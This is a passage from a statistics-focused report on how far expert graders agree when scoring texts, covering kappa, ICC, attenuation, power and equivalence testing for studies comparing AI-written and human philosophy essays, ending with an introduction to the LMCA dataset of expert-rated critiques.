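Correcting for severity doesn't always help much. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.16 between pairs of reviewers at CCN, a neuroscience conference. Adjusting for the part of the scale each reviewer used didn't raise it above 0.19. Most of the disagreement was about which submissions were better, which adjusting for severity can't remove.

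### Measuring agreement on yes-or-no verdicts

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of texts on which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but includes agreement by luck. The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update* gives the example of two raters who pick a journal tier from 0 to 5 at random and still agree one time in six. Most agreement statistics therefore use a formula of this kind:

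(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The statistics differ in how they estimate chance.

Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each grader gives each verdict. If two graders both call 90% of critiques sound, they would agree by chance 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Gwet's coefficient (in its basic form, AC1) is based on the assumption that chance agreement is low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. For these two graders, chance agreement is calculated as 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled among the texts. With two graders and many texts, it is usually close to kappa.

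The next table shows all four measures for three pairs of graders, each judging 100 critiques. The graders in the third pair don't read the critiques, and each marks a random 90% of them as sound.

| Pair | Both say sound | Both say unsound | Split verdicts | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the critiques sound | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
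| Most critiques sound | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Verdicts at random | 81 | 1 | 18 | 82% | 0 | about 0 | 0.78 |

The first two pairs disagreed on the same number of critiques, but the second pair's kappa is little more than half the first pair's. The lower kappa reflects a real difference in how well the graders agreed on which critiques were unsound. In the second pair, each grader called ten critiques unsound, but they agreed on only five of those, which is poor agreement if the purpose of the study is to find bad critiques. Some statisticians still regard such a drop in kappa as a defect in the measure, and Gwet designed his coefficient to avoid it.

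Gwet's coefficient is more seriously misleading in the third row, where it is 0.78 for graders who read nothing. It is high because both usually say "sound," so a study that reported only this coefficient could make a worthless panel look good. Publishing the counts of each verdict alongside any coefficient lets readers see whether one verdict dominates.

Percentage agreement and ordinary kappa also treat a 6 and a 7 as just as much of a disagreement as a 2 and a 9, which is a fault when scores run from 1 to 10. Weighted kappa penalizes large gaps more than small ones. Alpha can do this too, and it allows for any number of graders and for missing scores, so it suits a study in which four of 24 graders read each essay. But it counts differences in graders' severity as disagreement even when the researchers have corrected for them.

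### Calculating an intraclass correlation

The most common measure for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates reliability directly. In the example near the start of this report, three philosophers who nearly agreed gave four essays these scores.

| Essay | Scores | Average | Variance of the three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 8 | 7.33 | 0.33 |
| B | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | 0.33 |
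| C | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 | 0.33 |
| D | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 | 0.33 |

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The calculation needs two quantities. *W* is the average variance within an essay's scores, here 0.33. *B* is the variance of the four averages (2.84) multiplied by the number of graders, which gives 8.53. Then, with *k* graders,

ICC for one grader = (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*k* − 1) × *W*) = 8.20 / 9.19 = 0.89

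ICC for the average of all the graders = (*B* − *W*) / *B* = 8.20 / 8.53 = 0.96

When the same philosophers disagreed, the essays' averages were the same, so *B* is still 8.53, but *W* rises to 8.83. The ICC for one grader is then −0.01, effectively zero. Neither estimate is precise with only four essays. A 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 0.89 runs from about 0.55 to 0.99.

Researchers have to say which ICC they are reporting, because the version for an average is always higher when there is any agreement at all. At the Dam Foundation, one of the Norwegian funders, the ICC was 0.18 for one reviewer and 0.50 for the average of the four or five who read each application. Both figures are correct. The first describes how far two reviewers agree, and the second how far the funder can trust the score it actually uses. The Spearman–Brown formula converts one into the other:

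reliability of the average of *k* graders = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the ICC for one grader.

Researchers must also choose whether to count differences in severity as disagreement. Suppose the third philosopher in the table had scored every essay 3 points lower. The formula above would then give an ICC of 0.43 for one grader, even though the three philosophers would rank the essays almost exactly as before. The ICC for consistency, which ignores constant differences between graders, would still be 0.88. It is the right version when every grader scores every essay, because a severe grader then lowers all the averages equally. When different graders read different essays, it makes the scores look more trustworthy than they are, unless the researchers have corrected for severity.

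### The same graders with a narrower range of texts

An ICC measures disagreement between graders relative to differences between texts. Suppose the true quality of a set of essays has a standard deviation of 2 points and each grader's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5. The ICC for one grader is then 2² / (2² + 1.5²) = 0.64. If the researchers keep only essays of similar quality, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ICC drops to 0.10, even though the graders' errors are no larger.

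Real scores from the Norwegian funders show this. On a scale from 1 to 7, reviewers at the Dam Foundation differed from their application's average by 0.54 points, and reviewers at the Kavli Trust by 1.00. By this measure, the Dam Foundation's reviewers agreed much more closely. But its ICC was lower, at 0.18 compared with 0.26, because the Kavli Trust's scores were spread about twice as widely.

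A study that compares AI essays only with good published work may have a low intraclass correlation (ICC) even if its graders are excellent, because the essays may differ little in quality. Adding deliberately bad essays would raise the ICC but would not help anyone tell the AI system from the philosophers. Researchers should calculate the ICC for the kind of essays they want to compare, and publish it with the typical gap, in points, between graders' scores.

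### How far experts agree outside philosophy

Bornmann and colleagues combined 48 studies of journal peer review, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average ICC for one reviewer was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.40), and the average kappa was 0.17. Studies of fewer manuscripts tended to report higher agreement. Their model predicts a reliability of 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for one of 500. This is probably because journals rarely publish small studies that find low agreement, so the true figure may be lower. Agreement did not depend noticeably on the discipline or on whether the reviewers knew who the authors were.

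Grant reviewers agree even less. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analyzed 23,414 ratings of proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* collects figures from earlier studies.

| Field and kind of text | Source | Reliability of one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
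| Journal peer review, sciences and social sciences | Bornmann and colleagues | 0.34 |
| Grant proposals, Austria, all fields | Mutz and colleagues | 0.26 |
| Grant applications, four Norwegian funders | Hesselberg and colleagues | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Grant proposals, humanities and social sciences | *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* | 0.21 |
| Grant proposals, sciences | *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* | 0.19 |

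The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers agree less in the humanities than in the sciences. In the Norwegian data, reviewers disagreed by slightly more points on humanities applications than on those in other fields. In the Austrian data, reliability was higher in the humanities than in the biosciences. Both could be true if humanities proposals vary more in quality, since that raises the ICC without reducing the gaps between reviewers.

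Machine-learning researchers have measured how often whole committees agree. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, had two committees independently judge 170 of its 1,678 submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) explains that they formed the committees by splitting the reviewers at random, so neither should have been better than the other. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports disagreement on 23.0%.

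The two committees agreed on 77% of papers, but with an acceptance rate of 22.7%, they would have agreed on about 65% by choosing at random, because both rejected most papers. The 2021 figures also imply that each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Many of these disagreements were close calls. Disagreement drops to 16.0% if adjacent decisions on papers marked as borderline count as agreement.

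The committees agreed least about the best work. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. If philosophers disagree in the same way, a study can provide stronger evidence that AI essays are good on average than that a particular one is outstanding.

Essay marking varies much more. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed marks that five experienced markers gave to 60 physics scripts without knowing whether students or AI systems had written them. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words, on topics including interpretations of quantum mechanics and the debate between Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper about how science progresses. This makes the study one of the closest matches to philosophy.

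The intraclass correlation (ICC) for one marker was 0.035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.11. The average correlation between two markers' rankings of the scripts was 0.054. The marks all fell in a narrow range, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points out of 100. If markers had drawn marks at random from a bell curve of that width, their marks would have differed by 6.9 points on average. Two markers typically gave the same script marks 6.84 points apart, which is almost the same as the random figure, although many universities would consider a gap of that size acceptable.

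The ICC doesn't show whether the scripts were about equally good or whether the markers valued different things in them. For comparison, three markers who had reference answers to 1,151 short physics questions all agreed on 76.7% of them. Exact agreement was easier because the questions carried few marks, but having the reference answers must also have helped a good deal.

Psychology markers have agreed more closely than the physics essay markers. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested AI systems on 761 assignments from three British universities. Each assignment had only one human mark, so they could not measure agreement between markers and relied on older studies instead. One found correlations between first and second markers of 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory psychology units, and lower ones on optional units. Another,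 which used blind marking of exam answers, found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72. Because results range from nearly 0 to 0.93, each study has to measure its own reliability.

### What is known about philosophers

There seems to be no established figure for how far philosophers agree when they score the same texts, apart from the expert ratings of short critiques in LMCA. Bornmann and colleagues' analysis has no category for the humanities. A post listed on Daily Nous, "How Bad Is Reviewer 2, Actually? Data from a Philosophy Journal," indicates that some referee data exist. But comparing how harsh first and second referees are would not show how far they agree, because they could be equally harsh on average and still disagree about every paper.

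For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed members of American funding panels in the humanities and social sciences about how they reached decisions. Philosophy stood out as a difficult case because some philosophers thought that only philosophers could judge philosophical proposals, while panelists from other fields often had trouble seeing the value of the work. This is a good reason to recruit generalists from within philosophy, but the book has no reliability figures, so it doesn't show how far philosophers agree with one another.

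There is better evidence that philosophers' judgments change with circumstances. In experiments published in 2012 and 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. Scoring an essay is a different task, but an essay may similarly seem better after a bad one.

The blinding already requires random order, which guards against this if each grader gets a different order. Researchers can also have each grader score two or three essays again a month later. If graders disagree with their own earlier scores as much as they disagree with their colleagues, most of the disagreement is occasion noise, and adding graders will average it away. If they repeat their own scores but differ from their colleagues, the disagreement reflects stable differences in severity or philosophical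 taste, which extra graders would only measure more precisely.

Until someone publishes a figure for essays, researchers could plan on an ICC of 0.2 to 0.35 for one grader, which is typical of peer review elsewhere, and check it with a small pilot study. A low result wouldn't show that philosophy lacks standards. *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers* argues that we can't tell from peer-review kappas whether mathematics is an exception among the sciences, and similar caution seems wise for philosophy. According to Aarhus University's summary, *New article by Brad Wray*, Wray thinks critics overemphasize agreement between referees and that its absence doesn't discredit peer review. He may be right about journals, where an editor can learn something from two reports that disagree. His defense applies less well to a grading study, which reduces the graders' judgments to a number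 and needs that number to be meaningful.

### What happens when graders talk

Discussion can correct oversights. If one grader points out that an essay attributes to Derek Parfit a view he rejected, the others can look up the passage and lower their scores. But graders may also change their scores because a colleague is famous, a specialist, or unwilling to give up. Lamont found that panelists considered deferring to each other's expertise part of good conduct.

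In both cases, the graders agree more after the discussion, so greater agreement doesn't show that the discussion improved the scores. A better test is whether separate groups that discuss the same texts move toward each other. In 2017, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had four panels of experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health discuss and score the same grant applications. Reviewers within each panel agreed more after the discussion, but the panels agreed less with one another. If the discussions had mostly uncovered real mistakes, the panels should have converged. These were medical proposals, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with philosophers.

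Researchers could include a small version of this test in a philosophy study. Suppose four graders independently give an essay 8, 5, 7 and 4. The researchers pair the 8 with the 5 and the 7 with the 4, then let each pair talk. If the essay contains a mistake that anyone would recognize once they saw it, both pairs should end up with low scores. If the first pair instead settles on 8 and the second on 4, the graders within each pair now agree, but the gap between the pairs' averages has grown from 1 point to 4. In that case, one member of each pair probably deferred to the other's confidence or rank.

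Discussion takes time, so the researchers might reserve it for essays whose scores differ by 4 points or more. The graders can exchange written comments without names, which makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague. Anyone who changes a score should say why, and the researchers can check the factual reasons. The researchers should keep the independent scores as the main result and calculate the ICC from those alone, since graders who have talked no longer provide separate evidence. They can report the revised scores beside the independent ones, with a count of the changes that came from a mistake somebody could point to in the text.

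## How disagreement between graders limits what a study can detect

If one philosopher's scores have a reliability of 0.30, 70% of the variation in them is unrelated to which essays are better. Researchers can still learn a good deal from such scores if they collect enough of them. Noise in the scores biases correlations and win rates, but it doesn't bias the difference between two average scores and only makes that difference harder to detect. This assumes that graders make their mistakes independently, because averaging scores doesn't remove a mistake that all the graders share.

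### Scores as quality plus error

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement in psychology and education, treats each score as a sum:

score = quality + error

Quality here means the average score that a text would get from an unlimited number of independent graders. Trafimow (2014), in *Estimating true standard deviations*, defines the "true score" in much the same way. Error is whatever moves one grader's score away from that average. If errors are unrelated to quality, the two variances add up, so

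reliability = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Suppose the quality of a set of essays has a standard deviation of 1 point and one grader's errors have a standard deviation of 1.53 points. The variances are 1 and 2.33, so the reliability is 1 / (1 + 2.33) = 0.30.

With errors of that size, one grader's score is very weak evidence about an essay. *Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability* gives the usual formula for the typical error, which is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability). Here the typical error is 1.83 × √0.70 = 1.53 points, so the 95% margin around one grader's score is about 3 points either way. The margin around the average of five graders' scores is still 1.3 points.

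The same model limits how closely scores can follow quality. Since errors are unrelated to quality, the covariance of score and quality is simply the variance of quality. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

correlation of score with quality = √reliability

which is √0.30 = 0.55 for one grader. An AI judge that knew the exact quality of every essay would therefore correlate at only 0.55 with that grader's scores, however many essays they both scored. Two philosophers from this panel would correlate at only 0.30 with each other, because both make errors. So an AI judge can agree with each philosopher better than they agree among themselves and still be well short of perfect.

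Researchers can also express the ceiling as an average error. For LMCA, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a flawless judge's ratings would differ from the main rater's first ratings by about 0.13 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What extra graders add

If the errors are independent, averaging the scores of *k* graders divides the error variance by *k*. The Spearman–Brown formula from the previous section is based on this. If a single grader's reliability (*r*) is 0.30, the average of three graders' scores has a reliability of (3 × 0.30) / (1 + 2 × 0.30) = 0.56. With five graders it is 1.50 / 2.20 = 0.68, and with ten it is 0.81. The second and third graders together raise reliability by 0.26, while the last five of the ten raise it by only 0.13.

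The reliability of a single grader matters at least as much as the number of graders. At 0.035, the figure for one marker of the physics essays, five markers together reach only 0.175 / 1.14 = 0.15. It would take about 59 such markers to match five graders with an individual reliability of 0.30. When agreement is that low, researchers would do better to improve the rubric, or to choose texts that differ more in quality, than to recruit dozens more markers.

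### Averages, standardized differences and win rates

Suppose the AI essays really are half a point better than the human ones. Grader errors average out to zero in both groups, so the expected difference between the average scores is half a point whether the reliability is 0.30 or 0.90. The observed difference in any one study may be well above or below that, and low reliability widens the range.

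Many researchers report a standardized difference instead, usually Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference by the standard deviation of the scores. Error increases the standard deviation, so it shrinks the result. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives the formula:

observed *d* = true *d* × √reliability

The half-point lead is 0.5 standard deviations of quality. One grader's scores have a standard deviation of 1.83 points, so the same lead appears as 0.27. Statisticians call this shrinking attenuation, and it applies to correlations as well. A reader who takes 0.27 for the real advantage will think it is about half its actual size. (The reliability in this formula should come from differences among essays by the same kind of author. If the AI essays are much better than the human ones, pooling the two groups makes the graders look more reliable.)

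A win rate is the share of AI–human pairs in which the AI text gets the higher score. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups,

expected win rate = Φ(true *d* × √reliability / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong proposed this kind of probability in 1992 as an effect size that people without statistical training could understand. If the AI texts are better by one standard deviation of quality, perfect grading gives Φ(0.71), or 76%. It isn't 100% because the groups overlap, and some human texts are better than some AI texts.

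| Graders per text | Reliability | Highest correlation with quality | Observed *d* when the true *d* is 0.5 | AI win rate when the true *d* is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 65% |
| Three | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 70% |
| Five | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 72% |
| Perfect grading | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 76% |

Grader error always pulls the win rate toward 50%, which makes the worse side look better than it is. Scoring more texts won't bring the 65% any closer to 76%, because 10,000 pairs and one grader would only give a very precise estimate of 65%. Two studies of equally good AI systems can therefore report different win rates only because one used more graders per text, so anyone who publishes a win rate should also publish the reliability of the grading.

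### How many texts a study needs

Power is the chance that a study finds a statistically significant difference when there really is one, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of texts they need in each group is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (true *d*² × reliability)

where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. For a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations, this is 62.8 divided by the reliability.

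| Graders per text | Texts per group | Readings in total |
|---|---|---|
| One | 209 | 418 |
| Three | 112 | about 670 |
| Five | 92 | 920 |
| Perfect grading | 63 | – |

A study can therefore still compare averages when reliability is low. Ellis gives a more extreme example, with a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations and a one-sided test. Perfect measurement would require 42 subjects in total, and a reliability of 0.10 would require 388. He concludes that researchers can test whether two groups differ with any positive reliability, provided they can add enough subjects.

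In the sample study of 40 prompts, four graders per essay give a reliability of 0.63. With 40 essays from each source, the study has 80% power to detect a true difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. In the earlier example, the published philosophers averaged 7.0, the AI system 6.5 and the students 5.5. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 point within each source, each difference between these averages has a 95% margin of error of about 0.55 points. The philosophers are clearly ahead of the students, by between 0.95 and 2.05 points, but their lead over the AI system could be anything from just below zero to 1.05 points. Detecting a true lead of half a point with 80% power would take about 100 prompts.

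This assumes that essays on the same prompt are no more alike in quality than essays on different prompts. If everyone writes better essays on some prompts than on others, comparing the essays prompt by prompt removes that variation and narrows the margin a little.

### More texts or more graders per text

The difference between two averages is uncertain partly because graders make errors and partly because any set of essays is a sample of what its authors could have written. Its variance is

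2 × (variance of quality + variance of error / *k*) / *n*

Adding essays reduces both terms, whereas adding graders to each essay reduces only the error term. This is why, in the table, a study with one grader per essay needs 418 readings in total and a study with five needs 920.

Research on judging the output of language software generally supports grading more texts rather than grading each text more times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave consistently steadier results than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated 15 combinations of data and budget, and spreading the labels over more items did better in all of them, significantly so in 14. The paper warns that this isn't a universal rule.

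*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) uses simulations to suggest that many human evaluations of language systems are too small, and it recommends more raters per item. With 100 items, even the less noisy setting required ten or more ratings of each to detect a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This advice differs from that of the other two studies because the simulations kept the number of items at 100, whereas those studies kept the total number of ratings fixed. If researchers can't get more texts, they can improve the estimate only by adding graders.

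Cost can also reverse the advice. A human essay in the sample study costs $300, far more than fifteen minutes of a philosopher's time. For a fixed budget, Ellis derives the number of readings per text that gives the most power:

*k* = √((1 − *r*) / *r* × cost of a text / cost of a reading)

The AI essays cost almost nothing, so the average cost across all 120 essays is $200. If a reading costs $25, the formula gives √(2.33 × 8), or about 4.3 graders, which is close to the four in the design. The 120 essays and 480 readings cost $36,000 in total. Getting the same precision with one grader per essay would take 84 prompts and about $57,000. If the researchers already had a large archive of student essays that cost $5 each to prepare, the formula would give 0.7, so one grader per essay would be best.

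Extra graders are also worthwhile when individual texts' scores matter, such as when a prize committee has to pick one essay or a study compares AI judges with the graders text by text. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) presents a method for comparing two AI models that accounts for variation in people's responses to each item. Collecting as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than spreading the same total over more items. The best split between texts and graders therefore depends on the statistic as well as the budget.

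Researchers should also avoid relying on a few people to do all the grading. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) shows that a study's power depends on how many people take part and how evenly they share the work, as well as on how many judgments they make. Suppose philosophers differ in how much they like AI systems' writing style, and this typically shifts the AI lead by 0.5 points from one philosopher to the next. If three philosophers grade everything, these differences alone leave a margin of error of almost 0.6 points, and adding more essays won't reduce it. With 24 philosophers, the margin is 0.2 points.

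Accounting for such habits can greatly increase the number of raters a study needs. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) modeled how each rater behaved across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. Those datasets are not about philosophy, so the numbers don't carry over. But a sample-size calculation that treats every reading as independent, as the table above does, will probably underestimate the sample needed.

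Even when one grader per text is the cheapest design, several graders should score some of the texts. Otherwise nobody can calculate the reliability.

### When the graders belong to different schools

Cheaper readings won't help if the disagreement is not random. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that variation among people's labels is not always noise that should be removed. In philosophy, some of this variation comes from graders' theoretical commitments. The utilitarian and the Kantian who scored the sheriff objection would probably disagree again if they rescored it next month, and other utilitarians and Kantians would tend to split the same way.

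Suppose that the variance in individual scores is 1 and has three parts. Differences in quality account for 0.3, where quality now means a text's average score across all schools. Another 0.2 comes from how well the text suits the grader's school, and 0.5 is individual error. Averaging over many graders from one school gets rid of the individual error but leaves the 0.2 untouched, because they all share it. The correlation between their average score and quality therefore can't exceed

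√(0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2)) = 0.77

The next table gives the correlation for panels drawn equally from one, two or four schools out of a large number.

| Graders per text | One school | Two schools | Four schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Unlimited | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

A study graded by four philosophers from two schools can detect as much as one graded by twenty from a single school. With four philosophers from four different schools, it can detect more than it could with any number from a single school.

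The usual agreement statistics would make a one-school panel look more reliable than a mixed one, because two graders' scores correlate at 0.5 when they come from the same school and 0.3 when they come from different schools. For 20 graders from one school, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.95. This suggests that the panel's average score correlates with quality at 0.98, but the real correlation is 0.76.

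The Spearman–Brown formula fails here because it assumes that averaging over *k* graders divides all of the error by *k*. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, prove that the formula describes how the reliability of a long test approaches 1, provided that its questions are a random sample from a large pool and their errors are uncorrelated. The questions need not all measure the same ability. By analogy, the formula will still work for a panel of graders with very different philosophical views if the researchers draw them at random from the whole profession. It fails if they recruit everyone from one department or through one philosopher's friends.

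The Spearman–Brown formula also covers only one change at a time, here the number of graders. *Reliability of Health Information on the Internet*, which examined how much doctors agreed about medical postings online, mentions generalizability theory as a way to deal with several changes at once. In this example, the researchers could use it to estimate separately how much of the variance in scores comes from essays, graders and schools. They could then predict whether adding a third school would make the scores more reliable than adding six graders from the two schools they already have.

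Researchers can estimate the school component only if at least two graders from each of several schools grade the same texts. They can then compare agreement within schools with agreement between schools. A grader's school is not always obvious, but the views the grader recorded before reading any essays give a good indication.

Scores of 3, 3, 7 and 7 on an essay suggest two camps of graders, while 4, 5, 5 and 6 suggest ordinary variation. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) proposes an "Opposition Index" to identify items on which raters take opposing stances, and suggests assigning more raters to items likely to divide people. However, its models often underestimated the opposition on the most divisive items. Philosophers who choose the prompts can probably predict some of these splits from the topic alone.

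All these figures depend on the assumption that the average across schools is the right standard. A Kantian could object that if Kant was right, the utilitarians' low score for the sheriff objection is a mistake, and adding more utilitarians makes the average less accurate. No calculation can settle that objection, and even someone who accepts the average has to decide whether to count each school equally or in proportion to its membership. An essay that gets 8 from Kantians and 4 from utilitarians averages 6 if the two schools count equally, and 5 if three-quarters of the panel are utilitarians and every grader counts equally. This is another reason to publish each school's scores separately.

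### Errors that every grader shares

Graders from every school may also make the same mistake. If philosophers generally overrate fluent prose, an essay's average score will reflect its fluency as well as its philosophical merit, however many of them grade it. In the example, 0.1 of the 0.3 attributed to quality might really be due to fluency. Every agreement statistic would stay the same, but the average score from even an unlimited panel drawn from every school would correlate with philosophical merit at only √(0.2 / 0.3) = 0.82.

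Shared errors do more damage when they favor one source. If AI essays are more fluent and every grader adds 0.4 points for it, the AI average is 0.4 points too high. Because the errors no longer average zero within each group, the difference between the averages is wrong too. More essays and more graders would narrow the margin of error but leave this bias in place. Ellis makes a similar point that adding similar items or raters doesn't help if a test measures the wrong thing.

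Agreement between graders can't reveal an error they share, so researchers need other ways to find it. They can plant a known fault, such as an invalid step, in a few extra essays and count how many graders find it, as Mahoney did by accident. They could also compare the scores of original and rewritten essays to detect a preference for fluency. Both methods test only for errors that researchers have already thought of.

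### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean parity

A study with noisy scores and few texts will often miss a real difference. With 40 texts in each group, one grader per text and a reliability of 0.30, a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations reaches statistical significance only about 23% of the time. If researchers took the nonsignificant results in the other 77% of cases as evidence that AI writes as well as humans, poor measurement would be partly responsible for that conclusion.

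The study of Old English commentaries shows how easily this can happen. The students' lead of 3.11 marks was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10), and Revell and colleagues conclude that the AI commentaries performed "comparably well." A confidence interval gives a different impression. With 68 commentaries, a *p* of 0.10 corresponds to a difference of about 1.67 standard errors, so

standard error = 3.11 / 1.67 = 1.86 marks

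95% interval = 3.11 ± 2.00 × 1.86, or about −0.6 to 6.8 marks

The data are compatible with anything from an AI lead of 0.6 marks to a student lead of 6.8 marks, which is two-thirds of a degree class. Revell and colleagues used a stricter threshold for significance, *p* < 0.01, so the students would have needed a lead of almost 5 marks for the difference to count as significant.

Attenuation also makes the gap look smaller. The marks have a standard deviation of about 7.5, so the students' lead is 0.41 standard deviations. Each mark came from a single examiner. If these marks had a reliability of 0.30, the standard deviation of quality would be 7.5 × √0.30 = 4.1 marks, and the lead would be about 0.75 standard deviations of quality. The reliability is an assumption, but Trafimow recommends reporting corrected standard deviations because random error inflates the uncorrected ones.

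To show that two groups are about equally good, researchers need an equivalence test. Drug regulators use such tests to decide whether a generic drug works similarly enough to the original. The researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test whether the data rule out a difference beyond the margin in either direction. At the usual 5% significance level, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

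For the Old English commentaries, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 6.2 marks. The study shows neither a difference at the usual 5% level nor equivalence within 3 marks, or even within 5 marks, which is half a degree class. If the AI and student commentaries were equally good, the researchers would need about 107 of each to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 3 marks. With five examiners per commentary and the same assumed reliability of 0.30, they would need about 47 of each.

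Researchers should choose the margin before they see any scores, since otherwise they can pick one just wide enough to show parity. In the sample study, they could use half the gap they expect between doctoral students and published philosophers. If they expect a gap of 1.5 points, the margin is 0.75. An AI system that tied with the philosophers would have a 90% interval of about −0.47 to 0.47, which is inside the margin. One that trailed by half a point would have an interval of about 0.03 to 0.97, which extends past 0.75, so the researchers couldn't claim parity.

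Researchers testing for equivalence should also state the margin in points rather than in standard deviations of the scores. Suppose they treat differences below 0.3 standard deviations as unimportant. When the reliability is 0.30, a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations in quality appears as a difference of 0.27 standard deviations in the scores. With enough texts, a poor panel would therefore wrongly show equivalence where a good panel would find a difference. With a margin in points, poor grading widens the confidence interval and makes equivalence harder to show.

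### Apparent gaps between philosophy and science

Comparisons of AI's ability in philosophy with its ability in science usually use tests with different reliabilities. Suppose an AI system's texts are 0.5 standard deviations worse than experts' texts in both philosophy and physics, and that its ratings of texts have a true correlation of 0.80 with quality in both fields. Suppose also that the philosophy scores have a reliability of 0.30, while the physics scores have a reliability of 0.90 because the physics markers work from model answers.

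| | Philosophy | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the human scores | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| AI writer's observed deficit, in standard deviations | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| AI judge's observed correlation with the scores | 0.44 | 0.76 |

The system is equally good at philosophy and physics, but noise in the philosophy scores hides the weakness of its philosophical writing and makes it look incompetent as a judge. As a result, it seems to write better philosophy than physics, relative to experts, and to judge philosophy much worse.

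Unequal reliability can also hide a real difference between fields. If the AI writer's true deficit were 0.80 in philosophy and 0.46 in physics, both would appear as 0.44, and a reader would wrongly conclude that it was about equally far behind the experts in both fields.

Dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the reliability corrects for this. In the table, the corrected correlation is 0.80 for both philosophy (0.44 / √0.30) and physics (0.76 / √0.90). But the reliability is an estimate, and when it is low, a small error in it can change the corrected correlation a lot. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a standard error for the corrected correlation that accounts for this. If the AI judge and the graders scored 100 texts and the reliability of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.07, the 95% interval for philosophy runs from 0.46 to about 1.15, although no correlation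 can exceed 1. For physics, where the reliability has a standard error of 0.02, the interval runs from 0.71 to 0.89. Even after correction, these data couldn't show whether the AI system judges philosophy as well as it judges physics.

The kind of task can affect agreement between graders more than the field does. In the physics marking study, markers agreed far better about short structured questions than about essays, and Yeadon and colleagues point out that noisy human marks limit what anyone can conclude from an AI judge's agreement with them. The average of five markers' essay marks has a reliability of about 0.15, so even a flawless judge's marks would be expected to have a correlation of only 0.39 with it. Comparing an AI system's marks for philosophy essays with its marks for structured physics questions would therefore mix the effect of subject with the effect of format. A fairer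 comparison would use essays of the same length in both subjects, with the same number of expert graders for each essay, and would report the graders' reliability in each subject.

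## A full example of expert-rated objections to philosophical positions

The most detailed evidence on how closely experts agree about philosophical arguments comes from LMCA, a dataset of positions, critiques of those positions, and experts' ratings of the critiques from 0 to 1. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alex Kastner of the AI safety organization Redwood Research built it with Ethan Perez of Anthropic.

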